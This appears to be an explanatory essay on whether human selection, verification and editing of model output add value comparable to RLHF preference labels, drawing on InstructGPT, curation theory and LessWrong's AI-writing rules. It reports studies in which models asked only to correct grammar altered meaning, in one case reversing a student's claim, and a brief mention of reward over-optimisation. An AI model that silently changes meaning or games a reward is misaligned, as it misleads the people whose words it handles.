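# Human feedback as labour: why reviewed AI-assisted work differs in value from raw model output

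## Model output, preference labels and synthetic data

In AI development, human feedback is people's judgements of a model's output, recorded so that developers can train on them. Chatbot companies buy these judgements in bulk. They pay contractors, who may write none of the text themselves, to read several answers to the same request and mark the best. They then train the next version of the model towards the preferred answers.

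Many people now make similar judgements without pay. They ask a model for a draft, discard the versions they dislike, look up a doubtful date, fix a paragraph and publish the result. Some writers argue that this is the same kind of work the contractors do, and that it gives the published text a value that raw output (model-produced material that nobody has selected, checked or changed) lacks. Critics reply that edited machine text is still machine text. Others think checking matters, regardless of who does it. All these positions rely on claims about how models generate text and how developers use judgements to train them.

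### How a model produces a sample

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special token that means "stop". The request that starts the process is called the prompt, and one finished answer is called a sample. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this random draw as the reason ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time.

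A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, and a flatter 51%, 31% and 19% or so at T = 2. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token, though Thinking Machines note that commercial services can still return varying answers.

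Always choosing the most likely token works badly for open-ended writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that methods which search for the most probable text produce bland, incoherent or repetitive prose. It also found that the model's probabilities are unreliable in the long tail of improbable tokens. The paper proposed cutting off that tail and sampling at random from the tokens that together hold most of the probability. Because the sampling is still random, the quality of the output varies.

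Small differences between samples also grow as the model writes, so two samples can share an opening sentence and end up very different. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one poor token makes another more likely, because the model is then continuing a text slightly unlike those it trained on. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme case from a coding task at high temperature, in which 71% of the shortest fifth of each prompt's samples ran when executed, compared with 0.5% of the longest fifth.

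A batch of samples often contains an answer better than the average one, but finding it is difficult. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with a single try each. With 250 tries per problem, it solved 56% at least once, and software tests could identify the correct solutions. *ScaleDiag* (2026) had models find the right place to click on a screen. In 23.1% of cases, eight samples included both right and wrong answers. The right answer often appeared only once or twice, and an automatic rule that chose among the points by their positions failed to recover it.

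*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) found that raising the temperature can lower the quality of a single sample while widening the range of valid answers that a set of samples covers. Someone who plans to choose from several samples may therefore prefer a higher temperature, even if the samples are worse on average.

### From a comparison to a better model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses records of people's choices to train a model towards the outputs they prefer. Developers turned to it because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. It also relies on the fact that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, treats as the basis of the method.

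The standard method for training language models on human feedback comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

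Before they compared any outputs, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model answered requests instead of just continuing the text.

The comparisons used about 33,000 more prompts. Customers had typed about four-fifths of them into OpenAI's public test page, and contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, the labeller saw four to nine samples. They scored each sample from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or invented facts. They then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. Ranking four samples compares six pairs, and ranking nine compares 36, so one ranking yields many preference labels, which are recorded judgements that one output is better than another for the same prompt.

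A preference label records only that one answer was judged better than another. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need not be correct; the label is still useful even if every answer shown is wrong. The judgement also depends on the instructions. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluation.

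The rankings go into a reward model, a second language model that developers alter so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. The labels contain no scores, only winners and losers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

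Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, then r(B) − r(A) is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that a labeller would choose A is 1/1.22, or about 82%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also give 82%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the winner. If the labeller picks A, as predicted, the penalty is about 0.2 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picks B, the penalty is about 1.7 and training pushes the scores towards each other more than four times as strongly. A label that the reward model could already predict adds little, so putting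 one value on all human judgements would ignore differences in how much they contribute to training.

The formula allows for disagreement between labellers. Two labellers who each choose A with probability 82% will agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among their labellers. They also split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on the groups that had supplied the training labels. The reward models therefore learned mostly preferences that the labellers shared, at least among people OpenAI had screened with the same test and given the same instructions.

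In the last step, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran this for 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 prompts, with no person reading the answers during the process. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because the score only approximates human preference, and a model trained too hard to raise it starts giving answers that score well but serve people badly. A labeller judges a handful of samples once, and the reward model applies what it learned from that judgement hundreds of thousands of times.

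Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made something up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The preference labels account for only part of the improvement, since the written demonstrations had already improved the model before the ranking data came in. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was not limited to the people who trained it.

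### Synthetic data and AI feedback

Training recipes have grown longer since InstructGPT. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that used about a million preference pairs and then added a stage where the reward came from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem was correct. A verifier is any person or program that accepts or rejects generated samples, including the programs that run these checks.

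Much of the other material in such recipes is synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. Models write new prompts, answer them, and filter the answers. Lambert judges that strong models have largely replaced people in writing example answers like those OpenAI's contractors once wrote by hand, except on some of the hardest problems. Carelessly reusing model output risks model collapse, a loss of quality or variety over several generations of training.

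Preference labels or scores can also come from a model instead of a person, which is called AI feedback. The best-known early case is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. Its developers write a list of principles. A model is then given a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the answer that fits those principles better. Training then continues much as in RLHF, but each label costs far less.

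The quality of these AI labels is less settled. Lambert reports that academic studies find they perform about as well as human labels, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. For example, models tend to rate their own answers higher. This is a practitioner's summary, and it somewhat understates human bias. Lambert's own chapter on preference data lists human biases that pass into models, including a preference for long answers and flattery.

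A model-written draft that a person has corrected is hard to classify in these terms, because the model generated most of the words but the person decided which to keep.

### Selection, verification and editing

Review is the general word for what a person does to a model's output before passing it on, and it covers three activities that are easy to run together. Suppose a model has produced this paragraph:

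OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. They ranked between four and nine answers for each prompt.

The number is ten times too high, and the last sentence is padding.

Selection, or curation, means keeping some outputs and discarding others without changing them, so it can't remove a fault that all the outputs share. If an author chooses the least wordy of three drafts of a passage, and all three wrongly give a number as 400, the error still goes into print.

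Verification means checking the output against something outside it, such as a source, a test or a proof checker. The author opens the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, finds "about 40", and now knows that the first sentence is false and the second true. The text itself has not changed yet. Verification doesn't catch the padding, because it contains hardly anything to check.

Editing means changing the output itself, as when the author replaces 400 with 40 and deletes the last sentence. But people can edit without verifying. Someone who polishes the last sentence without checking the number leaves the paragraph false and probably makes it more persuasive.

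By these definitions, the InstructGPT labellers were mostly selecting. The question they answered about invented facts required a little verification, and the ranking task involved no editing. An author who picks the best of three drafts is therefore doing work very close to what the labellers were paid for. A plain preference label doesn't record the work of tracing a figure to its source and repairing the sentence.

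Companies already use judgements they don't pay for. Lambert notes that ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, that other products collect a thumbs up or down, and that image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and train on the user's pick. In each case, the company keeps the record. An author working on a draft may make such choices several times a page, but the published text shows only the results. That text could still be valuable to a reader, who gets fewer errors, and separately to a developer who later trains a model on it. If a judgement on a model's output is valuable when a company pays a contractor for it, is it also valuable when an author makes it, unpaid, before publishing?

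## The view that human review adds what a preference label adds

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning, has argued since 2022 that it is. The argument runs through several short posts on different problems: whether models will choke on their own output, what a forum should let its members post, why so many AI illustrations are dull. None of the posts sets it out in full. Pieced together, it goes like this:

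1. People can recognise a good output more easily than they can produce one.
2. Anyone with the same model and a similar prompt can generate raw output, so a copy of it gives readers and developers almost nothing they couldn't get for themselves.
3. A person who selects, corrects or comments on an output draws on knowledge or taste that the model lacked, and the result depends on it.
4. Later models can learn from that human contribution, as they already do in RLHF.
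5. Reviewed output therefore has a value, both to readers and as training data, that raw output lacks.

### Human information in model text

In May 2022 critics were predicting that pictures from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, would fill the web and spoil the training data of every later model. Gwern answered in *Model Collapse Won't Happen* that people choose which pictures to publish, posting the ones they like and mocking the ones they don't, and that "it is easier to recognize good samples than to create them". The more selective people are, the more a later model can learn about which pictures are good. Even a tweet mocking a badly drawn hand helps, because the hashtag #dall-e-fail labels the picture as bad.

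In April 2025, Gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* linked this view to paid labelling. It names RLHF as the most famous case of people adding information to model output, and includes everyday habits such as editing an output, voting on it or sharing it as other cases. A random sample from GPT-3 might be useless to a later model, but it would have some value if a person had picked it out of 1,024, or had cited it without complaint, which suggests that it was at least acceptable. Gwern considers pointing out a mistake especially valuable.

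The same post weakens the argument in two places. First, raw output is sometimes impossible to reproduce, and a later model can learn from it even if nobody has reviewed it. For example, someone may generate a blog post from private documents that no other model will ever see, or a model may call a chess program and write down moves that took a great deal of computing to find. Second, Gwern allows that other models can also do the selecting and editing. Taken literally, then, the argument makes human review one of several ways to add value to model output.

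### What readers gain

In August 2024, Gwern had argued for human review on readers' behalf in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposal for LessWrong, a discussion forum with many members who work on AI. The proposal suggested requiring people to improve AI-written or AI-edited text before posting it, unless they openly present it as a sample of what a model writes. They could improve it by filtering, criticising, fact-checking or editing it, or by comparing several models' answers. Someone who posts a model's answer as a contribution to a discussion should have checked that the references exist and support the text. Someone who had a model polish their draft should have checked that the changes were improvements.

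Gwern's reason is that any reader can paste the question into ChatGPT and get much the same answer, so a raw copy on the forum saves nobody any work and takes up readers' time. Gwern holds that a comment should never take its author much less effort to write than it takes others to read. At 250 words a minute, a hundred people reading a 500-word answer spend more than three hours in total, while the person who pasted it may have spent ten seconds.

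Other writers make similar distinctions. The programmer Simon Willison, in *40 posts tagged "slop"*, defines slop as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". A social-media post that Willison quoted in March 2026 applies the effort test, calling slop anything that takes more human time to consume than to produce. In March 2025, LessWrong adopted a rule close to Gwern's. Authors on the site must add significant value to what the model wrote, vouch for all of it and spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or ten minutes on that 500-word answer.

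A raw answer can still give readers something, because they could reproduce it only if they thought of the question, and a good prompt may contain most of what its author knows. One person replying to the LessWrong rule pointed to two well-received posts that credited the writing to Claude, Anthropic's model. The commenter guessed that the posts' author had contributed a great deal in conversation with Claude and then edited the text very little. In another post from 2025, Gwern partly answers this by arguing that output is uninformative if a prompt could replace it with no loss. By that test, the human contribution to such posts is mainly in the conversation, and readers might do as well with a copy of it. Either way, a person can add something before review as well as during it.

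Verification is an awkward case too. If an author checks every sentence of a draft and finds no errors, the published text is identical to the raw output. Readers gain assurance, but only if they know about the check and trust the person who made it.

*Bits In, Bits Out*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, argues more broadly that people get better text out of a model when they put more of their own information in. It cites a study of books on Amazon since 2022 that measured quality by the number of customer ratings. The average book got worse, the top 1,000 in each category improved somewhat, and the top 100 didn't change. One would expect this pattern if many people published drafts they had barely read. But the number of ratings is a rough guide to quality, and the figures don't show how much review any of the books received.

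### Counting the information

Gwern measures a person's contribution in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. Picking one sample from 1,024 carries 10 bits, picking one from four carries 2, and a single comparison between two samples carries 1. These are upper limits, because a choice carries less information when it is predictable, such as when three of the four drafts are gibberish.

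Human error lowers the figure further. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and two labellers each identify it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and solving for p gives about 0.84. The information in one such judgement is

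1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to about 0.36 bit. Nearly two-thirds of the original bit has gone.

The loss depends heavily on what people are asked to judge. *TaP* (2025), which tested a method for generating preference data, found that its human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time. That is about half a bit of information per comparison, ignoring the ties they could also record. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, which by the same calculation is less than 0.1 bit per judgement. Someone who picks the more persuasive of two drafts may therefore add very little that another reader would recognise.

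All these figures assume that a later reader or developer can see the whole choice, including the samples the person turned down. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that when someone draws n samples from a model and always keeps the best, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected output from raw output is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats (divide by 0.693 for bits). Here, the divergence is the average evidence in a kept sample that somebody selected it. It also limits how much the kept sample alone can reveal about the selector's taste.

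| Choice | Most it can carry if all samples are on record | Most the kept sample can reveal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bit |
| Best of 4 | 2 bits | 0.92 bit |
| Best of 1,024 | 10 bits | 8.6 bits |

Losing the rejected draft matters most for small choices, which are the kind authors usually make. The ceiling can also be much lower than the table suggests. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with only two possible outputs, both equally likely. Picking the better one conveys at most 1 bit, whether the person looks at two samples or a thousand. The same is true of a thousand drafts that differ only in whether they contain one particular error.

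In March 2025, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern estimated the bits of human input in a Midjourney picture of an eye in a jar, made for the error page of Gwern's website. The estimate is up to 13 bits for about 9,000 earlier ratings used to fit Midjourney to Gwern's taste, 9 for a style reference, 20 for an eight-word prompt, 20 for five to ten rounds of choosing one picture from four, and about 3 for retouching and enlarging the result. The total is under 65 bits, compared with fewer than 10 for a typical blog illustration, where the author types a few obvious words and takes the first picture.

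These estimates are rough. A single pick from 9,000 options carries 13 bits, but 9,000 separate either-or ratings could carry up to 9,000 bits, so 13 bits isn't the upper limit that Gwern calls it. The list is still useful for separating review from everything else. Only about 23 of the 65 bits come from selecting and editing, and the rest were added before Midjourney generated any images.

Human review doesn't add information in proportion to the effort it takes. Gwern estimates that the picture contains about six times as much information as the lazy version and took perhaps a hundred times as much work. Some of that work was rejecting malformed pictures that a better generator wouldn't have produced, so people should need to do less of this general quality control as models improve. Gwern expects people will still need to select pictures when the model lacks information about their purpose.

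The number of bits a choice adds does not measure its value. Someone who chose among 1,024 samples by tossing a coin ten times would also add 10 bits, but those bits would record only how the coin landed. A small number of bits can also matter a great deal. If each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 ranking prompts had come with nine answers, the rankings would carry less than 100 kilobytes in total, even allowing for ties. Yet those rankings helped InstructGPT beat the much larger GPT-3.

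A correction can provide more information per draft read than a preference label. Suppose an author changes "400 contractors" to "40 contractors". If the error was equally likely to be in any of 16 places, and the right figure equally likely to be any of 32 numbers, the correction carries 4 + 5 = 9 bits. Choosing one of 1,024 samples carries 10 bits, but the author made the correction after reading only one draft. The correction also identifies something the model got wrong. A later model should learn more from a confirmed mistake, as from a label that a reward model failed to predict, than from another example of what the model already does well. Experiments on edits and corrections are needed to determine whether training methods can use this information.

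### When the next model trains on what people kept

The best mathematical support for the comparison with RLHF concerns selection alone. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from how Midjourney users pick one of four pictures to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it gets none of the rejected ones. The paper works out what happens when a model is trained on the chosen samples and generates new ones, people choose again, and the cycle repeats.

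In the paper's model, a person sees K samples and keeps one. The chance of keeping sample x is proportional to a weight w(x) = exp(r(x)), where r(x) represents how much people like x. With two samples, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models. The next model trains only on the kept samples, and the proof assumes it learns to reproduce their proportions exactly.

Let p(x) be the share of the current model's output that consists of x. Each of the K places in the batch holds x with probability p(x). When x is there, the person keeps it with probability w(x) divided by the total weight of the batch. Adding up the K places gives the share of x in the next model's output:

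p_next(x) = p(x) × K × average of [w(x) / (w(x) + weights of the other K − 1 samples)]

With K = 1 there are no other samples, the fraction is 1, and the share doesn't change. In this idealised setting a model that trains on its own raw output learns nothing. For very large K, the total weight of the batch is close to K times the average weight of the model's output, so K cancels:

p_next(x) = p(x) × w(x) / (average weight)

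Each further round multiplies the weight of x by exp(r(x)) again. After t rounds, the share of x is proportional to p₀(x) exp(t × r(x)), where p₀(x) is the share of x in the original model's output.

RLHF leads to the same expression as repeated selection. It usually aims to maximise the average of r minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is β times the KL divergence between the trained and starting models. The exact solution is proportional to p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), which matches the result of t rounds of selection when β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as RLHF with a β of 0.1, and more rounds correspond to a weaker penalty.

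A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of a model's samples are good, and people give a good sample three times the weight of a bad one. With K = 2, a quarter of the pairs contain two good samples, so the person keeps a good one. Half contain one of each, and the person keeps the good one three times in four. The good share among kept samples is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%. Repeating the calculation for other batch sizes and further rounds gives:

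| Samples per choice | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw output) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 69.4% | 84.3% | 92.9% |
| Very many | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% |

In this example, the model moves towards what people prefer even though nobody writes a preference label, trains a reward model or saves a rejected sample. That supports the step in Gwern's argument from RLHF to ordinary selection. However, this process takes more human work than RLHF, because without a reward model to reuse their judgements, people have to make a new choice for every training sample in every round.

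### What selection costs

Selection improves the outputs but makes them less varied. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average weight rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, which reflects how much more people like some samples than others. Selection has no effect if people like all the samples equally. Otherwise, it removes some of the differences that the next round would need for further improvement. Under the paper's assumptions, the process ends with a model that produces only the highest-scoring outputs. This is useful when it eliminates false statements, but r measures only what people choose, so the process could also eliminate a style that a third of them love.

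To see this happen, the researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round it generated 50,000 pictures, and an image classifier, used in place of people, chose 2,500 to keep. When the researchers set the classifier to favour planes, the output collapsed towards planes within ten rounds.

They then had the classifier favour pictures it could classify confidently, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes grew increasingly unequal as training went on. The individual pictures didn't generally get worse, since a standard measure of their realism rose. So a selector can introduce a bias without intending to, and retraining can then enlarge it. The experiment doesn't establish how large the effect would be with human selectors, but Ferbach and colleagues give a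 reason for concern. They cite another image dataset whose raters, according to its documentation, came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy societies, and they consider a similar bias likely in JourneyDB.

Mixing in other data limits the damage. In the CIFAR-10 test, training on one-third selected samples and two-thirds real photographs kept the classes roughly even, while the average score still rose before levelling off. In the worked example, if half of each round's training data comes from the original model and half from very large batches, the good share settles at about 68% instead of climbing towards 100%. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a fixed limit on how far the model can drift, but it applies only while selected samples make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than a quarter for a menu of four pictures.

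The loss of variety also depends on everyone wanting the same thing. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models two groups with different tastes that take turns at random choosing among outputs. If the groups' favourite outputs are distinct enough, the model keeps producing both, in proportions close to how often each group chooses. Suppose one group makes 30% of the choices, and each group's choices boost the other's favourites at most a tenth as much as its own. By the paper's formula, the smaller group's favourites then make up between 22% and 33% of the model's output in the long run. The result also requires that outputs neither group favours keep becoming rarer.

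In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that people's tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. Without outside data, an output that starts with a large enough lead takes over completely, and people come to prefer it. If enough outside data is mixed in at every round, the model reaches the same stable mixture wherever it started. Reviewers who have picked up their taste from the model's output therefore have less to add that the model lacks, even though they make just as many choices.

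### What published text leaves out

A developer who collects text from the web has much less information than OpenAI had, because a published article shows only one version and doesn't indicate how many others there were. Ferbach and colleagues show that training can work without the rejected samples, but in their model every training sample was chosen over alternatives and comes from the model being trained. Real web text mixes the output of many models, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies the problems this can cause.

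Real web text also mixes reviewed output with raw output. In the earlier example, half of the model's samples are good. If one published text in ten was chosen from two drafts and the other nine are raw, a single round of training raises the good share from 50% to about 51%, rather than to the 62.5% it would reach if every text were reviewed. A developer could get the rest of the gain by training only on the reviewed texts, but would need a way to identify them.

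The reviewers' standards are also missing. Unlike OpenAI's labellers, authors share no instructions, so one may choose the most accurate draft and another the draft that will sell the most products. The mathematics of selection is the same for both aims, and selection moves the next model towards whatever mixture of aims the authors had. An author's choice adds information about what the author wanted, but a developer looking for accurate text may have no use for it.

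Some reactions to published text do leave a record. Votes and links are visible, and a comment that points out a mistake is better still, because the mistake and the criticism of it stay on the same page. That may be part of why Gwern values such comments so highly. An author who fixes the error before publishing helps readers more, since none of them sees it, but the fix removes the evidence that the model made a mistake. A later model can learn from the article that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, but not that an earlier model wrote 400.

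Authors could publish their drafts and corrections along with the finished text, but forum rules don't require it. Under LessWrong's 2025 rule, the author vouches for the result, but the text doesn't show whether or how the author checked it. LessWrong's revised rules of March 2026 define "LLM output" to include text that a model wrote and a person then edited, so the category covers both carefully corrected articles and unread drafts.

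## The view that edited machine text is still machine text

LessWrong's moderators deliberately grouped AI-written articles that a person had corrected with drafts nobody had read. They think people read the site partly to learn what its writers believe, and that a model's draft seldom shows this reliably, even after revision. Gwern, by contrast, would let people post a model's text once they had improved it.

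### How LessWrong's rule changed

LessWrong's 2025 rule on AI writing required authors to spend at least a minute per 50 words, which gave them time to read the text several times and make significant edits. The moderators also told authors to leave out anything they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". That last condition overrode the others. When the moderators announced the 2026 rule, they admitted that the old one had amounted to a ban on AI writing. They had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones.

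The new rule replaced the effort test with a definition. "LLM output" (an LLM is a large language model) includes text:

- "written entirely by an LLM"
- "written by a human and then substantially edited or revised by an LLM"
- "written by an LLM and then edited or revised by a human"

The definition excludes computer code and text "written by a human and then lightly edited or revised by an LLM". It also excludes text that a person wrote using facts or arguments found with a model's help, unless the person copied whole phrases from the model.

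The word "substantially" appears only in the second item, so a model can make light changes to a person's text without turning it into LLM output. The moderators' only guidance in the announcement on where light changes end was "We'll know it when we see it." One of them added in the comments that the line falls somewhere between suggesting changes to a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. The third item has no matching exception for people who heavily revise a model's text, so taken literally it would still cover a draft that an author had spent a week rewriting.

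Authors may publish LLM output if they put it in a marked block that names the model. Software rejects posts if the text outside these blocks scores too high on an AI detector, and this now applies to established authors as well as new ones. One moderator said the new rule forbids very little that the old one allowed. The dispute is therefore mainly about labelling and whether a draft that a person has carefully revised should carry a model's name.

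### Text as testimony

Much of the moderators' reasoning comes from an essay by LessWrong contributor TsviBT, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). TsviBT imagines two people who follow different thought processes but publish identical texts, and argues that readers should still treat the texts differently. An assertion commits its author to answering questions about it and to losing some reputation if it turns out to be false. Readers can also trace a claim back to the person who first made it and ask how they know. None of this works if the named author never held the belief.

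In the moderators' version, a reader asks an author why they are so confident of a claim. The author has to admit that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't that confident. This argument requires only that someone or something else wrote the sentence, so it doesn't depend on whether models have minds.

TsviBT also challenges authors who say they have checked a model's draft. If the draft contains something surprising that they haven't investigated thoroughly, they don't know enough to publish it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves, including what they learned. If it contains nothing surprising, they have no reason to post it. The claim that they could write something better is the weakest step, since many people understand a subject well but write about it badly, or have to write in a language they are still learning.

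Raemon, a moderator who was more worried about AI writing than the others, cares most about a different promise, the implied one that a published sentence is worth reading. A draft can pass every factual check and still not be worth reading, as with the padding in the example paragraph about InstructGPT's contractors.

The essay doesn't go as far as the 2026 definition. TsviBT grants that thinking about a text can improve it if the author would change it on finding a fault, and adds, "The more you change it, the less my objection applies, quantitatively." A careful check that finds no errors arguably also weakens the objection, because the author would have corrected any that turned up.

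How much testimony matters also depends on the kind of text. One person replying to the essay imagined two posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and is easy for anyone to check. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human-rights abuses. The number would be just as valuable if a model had produced it, but the accounts would be worthless.

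Most articles fall somewhere between the two. The same commenter had doubts about a post that Buck, a LessWrong author, had generated with Claude and then edited substantially. It contained first-person remarks about Buck's teenage years and friends, which a model could have invented. Buck then published the draft written before Claude's involvement, which already contained the remarks word for word. Readers couldn't have learned that from the finished post.

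Another commenter pointed out that nearly the same objection applies to human ghostwriters, who caused less trouble because they cost far more than a model. People often accept responsibility for words they didn't write, as a minister does when reading a speechwriter's text aloud. But this works only if they read the text closely enough to notice a sentence they don't believe, and the moderators doubt that authors read that closely.

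### Changes of meaning that authors approve

The moderators' second reason is that a model asked to edit a text tends to rephrase claims, add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning. They argue that authors miss these changes because the typical AI style makes people's attention drift.

There is good evidence that models change meaning when they revise text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models use an expert's feedback to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021. They compared the results with the students' own revisions, using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The students' changes were small and went in different directions, while the models' were larger and mostly went in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or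 grammar corrections.

One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". A Claude model, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready. It reversed the student's reason and deleted "perhaps". The students never saw these revisions, so the experiment doesn't show which changes they would have accepted.

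Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. A model then wrote another paragraph for each proposal, using the person's numerical rating, bullet points or own paragraph. Participants were asked to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

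About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did. The researchers left out cases where the writer preferred their own version, so these were texts that people might really have published. The shifts were smaller but still present when the model started from the writer's full paragraph.

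This is the best evidence for the moderators' second reason, though it doesn't prove that every shift was a mistake. The researchers compared each AI paragraph with the writer's own text, and some people sound less sure on paper than they are. Among writers who preferred the AI version, just over half said it reflected their opinion better. But most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, and they still approved paragraphs that made them seem so. Warning a new group about such shifts didn't lead them to edit more.

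The writers also had little at stake, since nobody would publish the paragraphs under their names. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check more carefully when a text matters to them.

Their results also complicate the comparison between writers' choices and preference labels. In a further experiment, the researchers generated several AI paragraphs for each writer and used reward models to pick the one least likely to distort the writer's position. This cut the added extremity by about 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. A developer who trained on such choices would probably reward the distortion. The choices do carry information about what writers like, as Gwern's argument requires, but what writers like can differ from what they believe.

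Interviews with people who wrote with an AI assistant suggest how they miss the shifts. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion, even though the assistant had a slant. One read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then "started hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence".

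Rewriting can also hide a change from a checker that reads everything. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly". In one version the rest of the passage stayed the same, and in the other a model reworded the other sentences. Four models judged whether the passage had kept its meaning. Rewording raised the share of altered passages they wrongly approved by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. One judge rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it in the reworded passage and called the shift minor.

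These checkers were models, so the figures don't apply directly to authors. Many of the rewrites may also have contained other changes. Giving the judges a short checklist covering certainty, frequency and scope cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. The warnings in Röttger's study were much vaguer, which may be one reason they failed.

None of this applies to people who use a model without letting it write for them. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a model. Those who let it write much of the essay were more likely than people without a model to take a neutral position, and they felt the essay was less in their own voice. Those who used it only for information or advice, or ignored it, wrote essays much like those of people without one. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of the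 difference may come from existing differences between them. Still, the result supports LessWrong's decision to exempt research help.

### Whether editing restores the author's style

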